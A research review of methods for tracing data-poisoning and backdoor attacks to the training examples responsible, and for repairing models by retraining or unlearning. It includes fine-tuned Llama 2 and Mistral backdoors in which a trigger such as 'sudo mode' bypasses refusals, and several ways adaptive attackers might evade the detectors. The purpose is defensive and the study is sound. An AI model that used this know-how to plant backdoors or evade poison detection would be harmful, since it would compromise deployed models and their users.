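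| CIFAR-10, BadNet (500) | 17.6 / 99.1 | 2.8 / 67.1 | 1.9 / 93.6 | 2.2 / 94.9 | 3.6 / 88.3 | 8.0 / 72.3 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger (125) | 2.9 / 100 | 0.9 / 96.8 | 0.5 / 96.8 | 0.6 / 100 | 0.5 / 78.4 | 0.1 / 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew (125) | 2.1 / 62.4 | 0.4 / 47.2 | 0.2 / 48.0 | 0.3 / 55.2 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 1.8 / 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet (350) | 37.3 / 96.9 | 3.2 / 70.0 | 1.4 / 100 | 1.6 / 96.3 | 1.3 / 82.6 | 5.3 / 85.7 |

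Li and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after retraining. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six cases. The next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three.

These successes came with many false positives. In the first row, Δ-Influence caught all 500 poisons at 13.3% precision, which means it flagged about 3,760 photographs, about 3,260 of them clean. A defender who wanted to punish whoever supplied the flagged data would accuse far more innocent contributors than guilty ones. The false positives do only modest harm when repairing the model, because the flagged photographs make up less than 8% of the dataset. In the same test, activation clustering flagged about 45% of the dataset and spectral signatures about two-thirds.

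In Li and colleagues' table, the frequency detector had three times the precision and nearly five times the recall of Δ-Influence against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10. This is an exception to their claim that Δ-Influence consistently has the highest precision.

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger photographs, plain EK-FAC also removed all three attacks, but its false alarms lowered accuracy more. In the BadNet test, the retrained model classified 69% of ordinary test photographs correctly after EK-FAC and 80% after Δ-Influence.

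Knowing about more bad outputs can also help the defender. In that test, Δ-Influence's precision rose from 49% with one known misclassified photograph to 67% with five, but ten gave almost no further gain. Against the frequency trigger, precision rose only from 26% with one to 29% with ten. A Witches' Brew attack has a single target, so the defender has only one bad output to work from.

The defender might instead start from a known poison in the training data, but this was unreliable when Li and colleagues tried it against Witches' Brew. It caught 84% of the poisons on CIFAR-100 and stopped the attack, but it caught only 8% on CIFAR-10, where the attack still worked every time. The poisons all push the model towards the same mistake on the target, but they don't necessarily have much influence on one another.

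Some of these results may depend on favourable conditions. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose thresholds for every detector that balanced poisons caught against false alarms. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't measure that balance directly. The defender could retrain with several thresholds and check whether the bad output disappears, but this would take more computing. The experiments also included no attacker who knew about Δ-Influence and tried to evade it.

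### Ending an attack with a fifth of the poisons

Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence caught only 19% of the poisons, yet retraining without the flagged photographs ended the attack. Li and colleagues then did the reverse, removing the 81% of poisons that Δ-Influence had missed and leaving the rest in. The attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was the same:

| Removed before retraining | Share of poisons removed | Attack success | Test accuracy |
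|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flagged photographs | 19.4% | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, missed poisons | 80.6% | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100, flagged photographs | 62.4% | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100, missed poisons | 37.6% | 100% | 72.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that only a few Witches' Brew poisons are really effective and Δ-Influence finds those. This is plausible because Witches' Brew aligns the poisons' combined gradient with the target's and doesn't require every poison to contribute equally.

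The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the flagged set on CIFAR-10, at 3.3% precision, contained about 97 poisons and 2,840 clean photographs, while the set of missed poisons contained no clean photographs. Some of the clean photographs may have helped the attack by making the target look more like a member of the wrong class. Removing only the 97 poisons would show whether they alone were responsible. The second row is easier to interpret: those 97 poisons, about 0.2% of the dataset, were enough for the attack to work without the other 403.

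Recall counts all poisons equally, so it can be a misleading measure of a repair. Activation clustering caught more than 93% of the poisons in five of the six main tests but succeeded in only three, while Δ-Influence succeeded with 19% recall. The recall needed also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues found that they could remove BadNet without catching every poison, but had to catch nearly all of them to remove the frequency trigger. A defender who can test the bad output again after retraining learns more from that test than from an estimate of recall.

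Shan and colleagues had earlier found something similar in a backdoor attack on face recognition, where the trigger was a real pair of glasses. Their method missed about 3% of the poisons. Leaving those out of training lowered attack success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisons. So the poisons a tracing method misses may often be the ones that contribute least to the attack.

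### Searching for groups of poisons

Because poisons work as a group, Shan and colleagues designed Poison Forensics to look for groups. It starts with the whole training set under suspicion and clears large batches of innocent examples until only the poisons remain:

1. For each example, calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it, by pushing the model towards giving every class the same probability.
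2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget that cluster while keeping its performance on the rest of the data.
4. Check whether the copy is still at least as confident in the wrong answer. If so, clear the cluster.
5. Split what remains and repeat, until there is nothing left to clear.

The test in step 4 works because forgetting clean data leaves the poisons with a larger share of what the model has learned. In a BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attacker's answer started at 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. It fell to 0.02 (about 98%) when the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) when it forgot a poisoned one, so the two kinds of cluster are easy to tell apart. The method borrows the idea of an example's effect on the parameters from influence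 functions, but it needs no inverse Hessian and only has to decide whether each cluster is poisoned.

Shan and colleagues tested the tracing method on six kinds of attack, tracing 1,000 mistakes for each combination of attack and dataset. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every case, including Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours, and the slowest case involved 2.6 million photographs of faces.

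These figures look far better than those for Δ-Influence, though the two sets of experiments aren't comparable. Both papers tested spectral signatures, whose precision against BadNet on CIFAR-10 was 95.3% in Shan and colleagues' tests and 3.6% in Li and colleagues'. This is partly because Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and Li and colleagues only 1%, and with fewer poisons, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged examples. But Shan and colleagues' error rates would still have given a precision of about 65% with 1% poisons, so the networks, thresholds or versions of the attack must also matter. Li and colleagues did not include Poison Forensics in their comparison, so we don't know how it would have done on their attacks.

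Shan and colleagues tested their method against attackers who knew about it. These attackers tried to make the poisons' gradients resemble those of clean data, to fill the gap between the two with extra examples, or to split the poisons into separate groups. The method's precision and recall stayed above 94% as long as the attack worked at all. Disguising the poisons mostly weakened the attack. In one case, attack success fell from 99.5% to 28%, while precision fell only to about 96%.

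In practice, a defender also has to find out whether poisoning caused the mistake, because models make ordinary errors and attackers can fool a clean model with a specially altered input. Shan and colleagues suggest checking this with the first round of their method. If forgetting either cluster weakens the wrong answer, the method can't clear either one of blame, so it rules out poisoning as the cause. This check was correct for all the ordinary errors and altered inputs they tried.

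They warn, however, that an attacker might craft a mistake that the method would trace to an innocent data supplier, and they recommend that a person review the evidence before anyone is punished. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) later extended this kind of tracing to federated learning, to identify the participants who sent malicious updates.

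### Does removing the flagged examples repair the model?

Retraining from scratch is expensive for a large model, so a defender may prefer to adjust the existing one to behave as if it had never seen the flagged examples. This is called machine unlearning. Li and colleagues tried retraining and four cheaper methods on the examples that Δ-Influence had flagged:

| Repair | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
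| Retraining | Starts again without the flagged examples | Removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy |
| Continued training | Trains the existing model further on the remaining data | About as good as retraining, with less computing |
| SSD | Shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the flagged examples than for the rest | Removed the attacks but lowered accuracy |
| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the flagged examples | Removed the attacks but lowered accuracy |
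| BadT | Trains the model to give random answers on the flagged examples | Failed to remove the attacks |

SSD and SCRUB performed poorly because most of the flagged examples were clean, and both methods damage whatever the model learned from flagged examples, whereas continued training only stops using them. When Li and colleagues combined SCRUB with EK-FAC or the activation-based detectors, which flag even more clean data, the attacks stopped only because the resulting models were ruined and did no better than random guessing.

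Continued training looks much less dependable in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested eight unlearning methods, using a complete list of the poisons and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. Continued training worked well against poisons meant to lower general accuracy. In one case, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 87%, compared with 89% for retraining. But it usually failed against targeted attacks, including Witches' Brew, the attack Li and colleagues found it worked against.

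The disagreement is surprising because the two papers used the same network and dataset. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues used more poisons (1.5% of the data instead of 1%) and strictly limited computation, while Li and colleagues removed thousands of clean photographs along with the poisons. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but neither paper shows which does. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods, also found that the methods' success against known poisons varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting.

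Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the cheaper repairs fail. The first is that poisons move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing their effect takes more training steps than the defender has allowed. The second is that poisons move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affect. Suppose a simple model predicts

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The poisons have given w₂ a large value. For a clean example, x₂ is 0, so the gradient for w₂ is also 0, and no amount of further training on clean data will change it. A model retrained from scratch with w₂ at 0 would never learn the backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues found support for both explanations in linear and logistic regression, but a deep network may be more complicated. The second explanation also fits Koh and Liang's finding that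 their attack worked by pushing in directions where the training data hardly varied.

Even retraining can fail if some poisons remain. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, put a BadNet trigger in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and assumed that the defender had found a random share of them. Retraining without the known poisons brought no improvement until the defender had found at least 80%, leaving at most 100 poisons, or 0.2% of the dataset. In other attacks, even fewer can be a problem. Influence-based tracing may do better than a random search at the same recall, because it tends to find the poisons with the most effect on the bad output.

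In these tests, only SSD removed most of the backdoor's effect when the defender had found just 10% of the poisons. Goel and colleagues explain this by showing that a few parameters mattered far more for the poisoned photographs than for the rest, so a small sample of poisons was enough to locate those parameters. But SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs by about 9 percentage points. It also failed completely when the bad data consisted of labels swapped between two classes, probably because that damage was spread over many more parameters. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) later modified SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

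The best repair therefore depends on which errors the tracing method makes. SSD can still work when some poisons are missed, but it is vulnerable to false alarms. Retraining can tolerate thousands of false alarms, but a backdoor may survive if the defender misses a few dozen poisons. Δ-Influence flags far too many clean examples but misses few backdoor poisons, so it works best with retraining, which takes the most compute.

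## Can poisons be found before anyone sees a bad output?

A defender who has not seen a bad output has to measure influence on something else, and the wrong choice can hide the attack. For example, a backdoor may have almost no effect on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, so its poisons may get low influence scores if the defender measures only those answers.

Researchers have found poisons without first seeing a bad output by searching for the attacker's target, measuring something general such as the loss on clean data, looking for training examples that support one another, or starting from a few poisons that an expert had already identified. All four approaches worked in tests, but each needs other information in place of the bad output, and that information can be hard to get.

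### Searching for the attacker's target

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who poisons a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The filter's owner has plenty of emails to test but doesn't know which ones the attacker chose. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose checking all of them. For each email, they measure the loss on whatever label the model gave, so the owner doesn't need to know whether that label is right.

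An ordinary prediction usually gets weak support from many training examples. If an attacker has changed a prediction with a few poisons, those poisons should influence it more strongly than usual. The owner therefore looks for emails where a small group of training examples has an unusually strong influence on the prediction.

Ordinary influence scores often fail to reveal a group of poisoned examples because the scores tend to be higher for examples the model fits badly, and the model usually fits poisons well. This bias comes from the loss gradient, which is the product of how fast the loss changes with the model's output and how fast the output changes with the parameters. The first factor is close to zero for an example that the model fits confidently.

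Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten 0 labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained with these images always called a new 0 an aeroplane, while networks trained without them classified handwritten digits almost at random, so the images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples. Influence functions even ranked photographs of frogs highest.

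Their remedy, renormalised influence, divides each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts. Suppose the gradient for a test input is (1, 0). An unusual clean example has the gradient (3, 4), and a poison the model has learned well has the gradient (0.1, 0). Their dot products with the test gradient are 3 for the clean example and 0.1 for the poison. After division by length, they are 0.6 and 1, so the poison ranks first.

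The version that worked best, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), applies renormalisation to TracIn by replacing the product of the two gradients at each checkpoint with their cosine similarity. Using several checkpoints helps because the poisons may still have had large losses early in training. In the test with the handwritten digits, renormalisation improved the ranking of the poisons, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, by up to 25 times.

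The full search, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call FIT, has four steps:

1. Choose the test inputs to check, and compute the renormalised influence of every training example on each one.
2. For each input, calculate how far each training example's score lies above the median, relative to the typical spread of the scores. The measure of spread has to be one that outliers barely affect, because the poisons themselves would inflate a standard deviation.
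3. Rank the inputs by, say, their tenth-highest result. This way, a single odd training example can't raise the alarm.
4. For the top-ranked input, remove the training examples above a cut-off and retrain. Repeat until the model changes its answer.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on speech, images and text. The table shows how much data they removed when they already knew one target and used GAS to find its poisons.

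| Attack | Poisons in the training data | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor: a burst of white noise makes the model mishear a digit | 300, spread over ten digits | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor: brighter pixels or faint noise | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poisoning: the model misjudges the sentiment of a chosen phrase | 50 in about 67,000 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
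| Image poisoning with correct labels | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

In the text attack, these percentages amount to about 50 poisons and 13 clean examples, or a precision of nearly 80%. That is far higher than Δ-Influence's precision on its own set of attacks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the known target, so its effect on other inputs is more informative. Cleaning based on one target cut the speech backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%.

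FIT was also nearly perfect at finding the targets of both backdoors and the text attack, and on the image poisoning attack it usually ranked the true target first. Hammoudeh and Lowd then had the image-poisoning attacker try to keep the poisons' renormalised influence low while crafting them, and the target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. Memory constraints limited the attacker to 40 poisons and four proxy checkpoints, so an attacker with better hardware might worsen the rank further.

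The main weakness is in the first step, where FIT can find a target only among the inputs that the defender checks. To find a backdoor, the defender needs inputs that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test set probably has none. This is less of a problem for a company that can check the live inputs its model receives, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to send the trigger. But by then the model has already produced the bad output, even if nobody has noticed it.

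Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect trouble if there are too few poisons to form a group, or if poisons make up about 10% of the data and no longer count as outliers. An attacker could also plant examples that make the defender delete too much good data. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data can be deleted before a person investigates.

### Measuring something general

A defender with no suspect inputs can rank training examples by self-influence, which is each example's influence on its own loss, as Koh and Liang did in their email experiment. This works well for isolated errors such as wrong labels, because the rest of the data pulls the model away from fitting them, which leaves them with large gradients.

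When hundreds of poisons teach the same trigger, however, the model fits all of them well, and deleting one hardly changes the loss on it because the others still teach the trigger. TracIn's version of self-influence depends on gradient length. Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted this length for their speech backdoor and one image attack, and found that it was a poor guide to which examples were poisons. In the speech data, many clean examples had larger gradients than any of the poisons, so a defender who ranked examples by gradient length would have checked those clean examples first.

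These plots don't establish how well self-influence works with the inverse Hessian included. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to gradients in low-curvature directions, which is where Koh and Liang's poisoned photographs harmed the model.

Average influence on clean data is another general measurement. It makes most sense for attacks that change the model's answers to ordinary inputs. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh used it to defend summarisation models against poisons like those in their own earlier attack, which needed no trigger. They fine-tuned a model on the suspect data and used DataInf to shortlist the 20% of training pairs with the largest average influence, positive or negative, on trusted documents. Then they flagged any pair on this shortlist that failed at least one of four checks:

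- A sentiment classifier finds that the summary has the opposite sentiment to the document.
- A safety classifier marks the summary as toxic.
- A factual consistency model finds that the document doesn't support the summary.
- The summary uses many more negative descriptions for one demographic group than for another.

With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the shortlist contained 71% to 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the type of attack. A random shortlist of the same length would contain 20%. Influence therefore helped locate the poisons, but more than half of the shortlist was clean. The checks raised precision to between 86% and 96%.

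The reported recall is harder to believe. It ranges from 84% to 94%, and for every model and attack it is higher than the share of poisons on the shortlist. For BART and reversed sentiment, for example, the shortlist held 86% of the poisons, but recall after filtering was 93%. A filter can only remove pairs from a shortlist, so these two figures can't both be right if the method works as described.

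The test also favoured the defence, because each check matched one of the four attacks that Thota and Nilizadeh used. A different kind of poison could have high influence and still pass every check. The defender could also run the checks on the whole dataset without calculating influence, but the main results include no figures for that simpler method.

Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent to repair the model. This reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the loss on the flagged pairs, and it stops if summary quality on clean data falls too far. At a 10% poisoning rate, it removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, while the score for word overlap with reference summaries fell by only 0.004.

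Retraining without the flagged pairs scored 100% and took 18 minutes, while gradient ascent took 14 minutes. Both follow an influence calculation that takes another 14 minutes, so gradient ascent reduced the total time from 32 minutes to 28. The saving is greater for larger language models, where the influence calculation took about three hours and retraining took several hours, but each round of unlearning took only about eight minutes.

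An attacker who knows about the method can choose poisons with lower influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence, the reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Low-influence poisons could also undermine their suggestion that defenders with no trusted documents treat low-influence training examples as clean, because the poisons would be among those examples. A backdoor might escape detection even if the attacker doesn't plan for this, since clean documents don't contain its trigger.

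The same paper includes a test for people who have a model but not its training data. The test makes small changes to the first sentences of a document, such as replacing words with synonyms, and measures how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for models whose training data was at least 10% poisoned. The test could warn a defender that something is wrong, but it can't identify the training examples responsible.

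### Looking for examples that support one another

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that searching the training data for anything abnormal also cannot work without an assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. The labels were still correct, and cats in hats are unusual but possible. Models trained on these photographs became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat.

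An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can be enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". A defender can't tell a planted trigger from a naturally occurring pattern from the training data alone, and so has to decide what kind of pattern to treat as suspicious.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square in the corner. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on images with the feature, when exactly k other images with that feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature is then

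s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the gain from adding one more such image. A photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with other dogs of that breed, whereas another photograph with some sky in it makes little difference to other pictures with sky. The assumption is that the trigger has a higher strength than any other feature that appears in the same number of images.

The argument for this is that g must rise steeply somewhere if the backdoor works. g(0) is low because a model trained without the poisons shouldn't give the attacker's label to images with the trigger, and g is high with all the poisons because the model then should. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker trigger instead.

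The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so they search for a group of training examples that help one another much more than outsiders help them. They measure this help with datamodels, which estimate how much the presence of each training example helps the model with every other example. A group's score is the difference between the two kinds of help. If each member gains 0.3 on average from another member and 0.01 from an outsider, for instance, the group scores 0.29 per member.

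Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from a random group and repeatedly swap one example in the group for one outside it, choosing the swap that raises the score most, until no swap raises it. They do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then remove the examples that most often end up in the final groups.

Tests of the method covered eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Before the defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. After the top-scoring 10% of the training data (20% in one case) was removed and the models were retrained, they correctly classified 83% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Where 1.5% of the data was poisoned and 10% was removed, at most 15% of the removed examples could have been poisoned.

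A defence that needs less compute, and assumes that poisons don't improve accuracy on clean data, gave better results than the datamodel method on six of the eight attacks. It did worse on the other two, in which the poisoned images had correct labels. In one of these, models correctly classified only 71% of images with the trigger after this defence, compared with 85% after the datamodel method.

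The assumption failed in one experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, and trained each model behind the datamodels on a random half of the data, which included about 1,250 poisons. That was more than enough to teach the backdoor, so one more poison made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths ranked a random poison above a random clean image only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained each model on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%.

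They could diagnose this because they knew which images were poisons. A real defender would have to guess the right subset size or try several, and each attempt takes an enormous amount of compute. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment, which is feasible for small networks and small images but not for a large language model.

The method always removes the highest-scoring examples, so it will delete good data if the dataset is clean. It is also poorly suited to attacks like Witches' Brew, because those poisons share no visible trigger and may have little influence on one another.

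### Starting from a few known poisons

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that an expert has inspected a small part of the training data and found a few poisons and some clean examples. For CIFAR-10, the defender needs 22 images: two confirmed poisons, and two confirmed clean images from each of the ten classes.

SAGE doesn't use influence. It compares images by the features that a separate network extracts from them, and that network has never seen the poisoned data. Han and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100, a different collection of small photographs, so that images with the same label would get similar features. An unknown image x then gets the score

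score(x) = Σ over known poisons of exp(τ · sim) / Σ over all known images of exp(τ · sim)

where sim is the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of a known image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE flags x if the score is at least 0.5. Han and colleagues give values of about 13 for τ in one of their tables, although another gives 3.5 for what appear to be the same settings.

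Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE flags it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, the score would be only 0.27. To score high, an image has to resemble the poisons clearly more than the clean images, because the comparison includes ten times as many clean images.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three targeted attacks with correct labels, including Witches' Brew. Each used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. Attack success fell to between 0% and 5%, from as much as 100% without a defence.

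Models trained from scratch on the cleaned Witches' Brew data lost about five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. This drop seems too large to be explained by removing fewer than 900 images. Models trained with the other defences in that comparison lost between four and seven points, so the retraining procedure may be partly responsible.

SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only half of the poisons, though it still reduced successful attacks from 6 of 20 trials to 2. Against four backdoor attacks that use correctly labeled poisons, it reduced success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%, so an attacker who can try again may still succeed.

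Han and colleagues didn't test any influence function. The closest they came was comparing SAGE with EPIC, which drops training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. In one Witches' Brew test, both methods reduced attack success to 5%, but EPIC removed about 20,000 images and caught only 60 poisons, while SAGE removed about 900 and caught 480.

SAGE had 96% recall and 54% precision in that test, compared with 19% and 3.3% for Δ-Influence against the same attack in Li and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different setups and started from different information, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that two known poisons may be more useful than one known bad output. They also suggest that plain similarity can be a better way to use known poisons than influence, since Li and colleagues found only 8% of these poisons with influence when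 they started from a known one.

The two poisons are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with altered images and correct labels. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two poisons. An inspector who recognises 14% of them would need about 1,400, and would probably also mark some poisons as clean. Han and colleagues did not test how such mistakes would affect SAGE. In practice, the known poisons might well come from investigating an earlier attack, in which case somebody has already seen a bad output.

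When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random rather than taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of about 200. They did not test an attacker who knows about SAGE, but they point out that such an attacker could make the poisons more varied, so that two of them would be little help in finding the rest.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the defender needs | Main cost | An attack it would probably miss |
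|---|---|---|---|
| Target search (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | Test inputs that include a target or the trigger | Gradients for all training examples at several checkpoints | One aimed at an input that nobody checks |
| Average influence and checks (*Detect, Unlearn, Restore*) | Trusted clean documents, and a check for each kind of poison | 14 minutes to three hours for the influence scores | A backdoor that leaves ordinary summaries alone |
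| Datamodel search (Khaddaj and colleagues) | A backdoor stronger than any natural feature | 100,000 small training runs | One whose poisons don't support one another |
| Similarity to known poisons (Han and colleagues) | Two confirmed poisons and 20 confirmed clean images | Expert inspection, then minutes of computing | One with very varied poisons |

Of these methods, only the datamodel search could start at once with nothing but the training data, and few defenders would have the resources to run it. A company that also keeps a record of its model's inputs could run the target search on those inputs, ask an expert to examine the few dozen training examples that stand out, and use any confirmed poisons to look for more with SAGE. None of the four papers tested this combination.

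## How well does tracing work on language models?

Apart from the summarisation defence and a few smaller tests, the tracing results so far come from image classifiers. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Δ-Influence) found that influence functions on language models traced a backdoor with one trigger fairly well but did much worse when the data contained several triggers, while a plain search for similar training examples kept working. Later methods get better results from influence, mostly by changing what the score measures, but few of the papers that propose them compare against the same similarity search.

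### One trigger, then five

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA. The training data taught the models to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". The three datasets had one, three and five triggers. For each test request and its answer, the researchers ranked the training examples by how strongly each method linked them to the answer. A training example counted as correct only if it had the same trigger as the test request.

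The three gradient methods tested were DataInf, the plain product of two gradients, and LiSSA, which approximates the effect of the inverse Hessian by repeated multiplication. The similarity search compared the model's final-layer activations at the last token.

The first figure in each table cell is how often the top-ranked example was correct. The second is the share of a shortlist that was correct. The shortlist is as long as the total number of correct examples, so this share is both the precision and the recall.

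| Model and method | 1 trigger | 3 triggers | 5 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, gradient product | 72% / 73% | 33% / 21% | 43% / 25% |
| Llama 2, LiSSA | 72% / 73% | 37% / 24% | 43% / 25% |
| Llama 2, DataInf | 73% / 76% | 52% / 35% | 26% / 27% |
| Llama 2, similarity | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 91% |
| Mistral, gradient product | 82% / 73% | 39% / 28% | 20% / 19% |
| Mistral, LiSSA | 82% / 73% | 39% / 28% | 20% / 19% |
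| Mistral, DataInf | 79% / 79% | 31% / 28% | 16% / 18% |
| Mistral, similarity | 100% / 98% | 100% / 95% | 96% / 89% |

The datasets seem to have had equal numbers of examples for each trigger and for no trigger. If so, random guesses would be right about 50%, 25% and 17% of the time with one, three and five triggers, which makes even the results for one trigger less impressive. With five triggers, DataInf on Mistral did no better than guessing.

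The scoring rule probably exaggerates the decline, though. If a method returns a poison with a different trigger for a query about "sudo mode", the table counts this as an error, even though finding that poison would help a defender who wants to delete them all.

Li and colleagues also tested harmful training data without triggers. They mixed 20 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, into up to 230 ordinary examples. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the largest mixture raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90%. When they traced harmful answers back to this mixture, the similarity search ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time on both Llama 2 and Mistral. The gradient methods did so at most 7% of the time on Llama 2 and 21% on Mistral, compared with 8% for random guessing on either model.

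Li and colleagues say the similarity search identifies nearly 100% of the harmful data in all settings, but this is true only of the top-ranked example. In the same mixture, a shortlist of 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral. Deleting that shortlist would leave about half of the harmful data in place on Llama 2 and most of it on Mistral.

### Why did the influence scores fail?

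Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that approximating the inverse Hessian loses the information that the inverse Hessian should add. In a very large model, most directions have almost no curvature apart from the damping constant λ, so the inverse there is about 1/λ and the influence score becomes a plain product of gradients. The results fit this explanation, since LiSSA and the gradient product scored almost the same in nearly every test.

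However, the argument holds only where the curvature is small compared with λ. If λ is 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction but 1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.9, so curvature still matters if the gradients lie mostly in the curved directions. LiSSA also started from the plain gradient and ran for only ten steps, which may have been too few to make a difference. The tests did not include EK-FAC.

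The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached the minimum that the influence formula assumes. The gradient methods' accuracy varied a lot between checkpoints, while the similarity search stayed accurate.

The third is that a change in parameters may be a poor predictor of a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data, but the harmless data changed the rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data by 91. This is weak evidence against influence functions because it compares only distances, while an influence score also depends on direction, through the gradient of the measurement.

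Another likely cause is the bias against well-learned examples that Hammoudeh and Lowd found in other networks. Li and colleagues trained on the harmful mixture for up to 50 passes, so the models had plenty of time to learn 20 examples.

### Why similarity works when poisons share a trigger

In the simplified last-layer calculation used to explain Δ-Influence, a training example's influence is feature similarity times error match. Suppose a poison has a similarity of 0.95 to the test input, but the model has learned it so well that the error match is only 0.002. Its influence is 0.0019. A clean example with a similarity of 0.2 and an error match of 0.05 has an influence of 0.01, so it ranks well above the poison. A similarity search ignores the errors and puts the poison first. (These numbers are invented.)

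The backdoor itself keeps the similarity high, because the model has to treat a request that ends in "sudo mode" differently from the same request without it, so its internal activations must differ between the two. This probably explains why the search picked out the poisons even though the data also contained harmful requests without a trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse.

A similarity search should do worse when clean examples closely resemble the harmful ones, or when the harmful examples do not resemble the behaviour they cause. For example, a story that Infusion has edited to make a model say "cat" instead of "bee" may look no more like that mistake than thousands of other stories do.

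Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested the case of clean examples that look harmful. Their benchmark compares attribution methods on several tasks, including finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. Researchers mixed in the unsafe examples but did not optimise them to hide their effect. The methods include the similarity search, gradient products, DataInf, EK-FAC and LESS, a relative of TracIn adapted to fine-tuning language models.

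In the harder version of the task, the clean data also contain safe refusals of toxic requests. Developers often include such refusals in their training data, and deleting them could make a model less safe. Attribution methods did substantially worse on this version.

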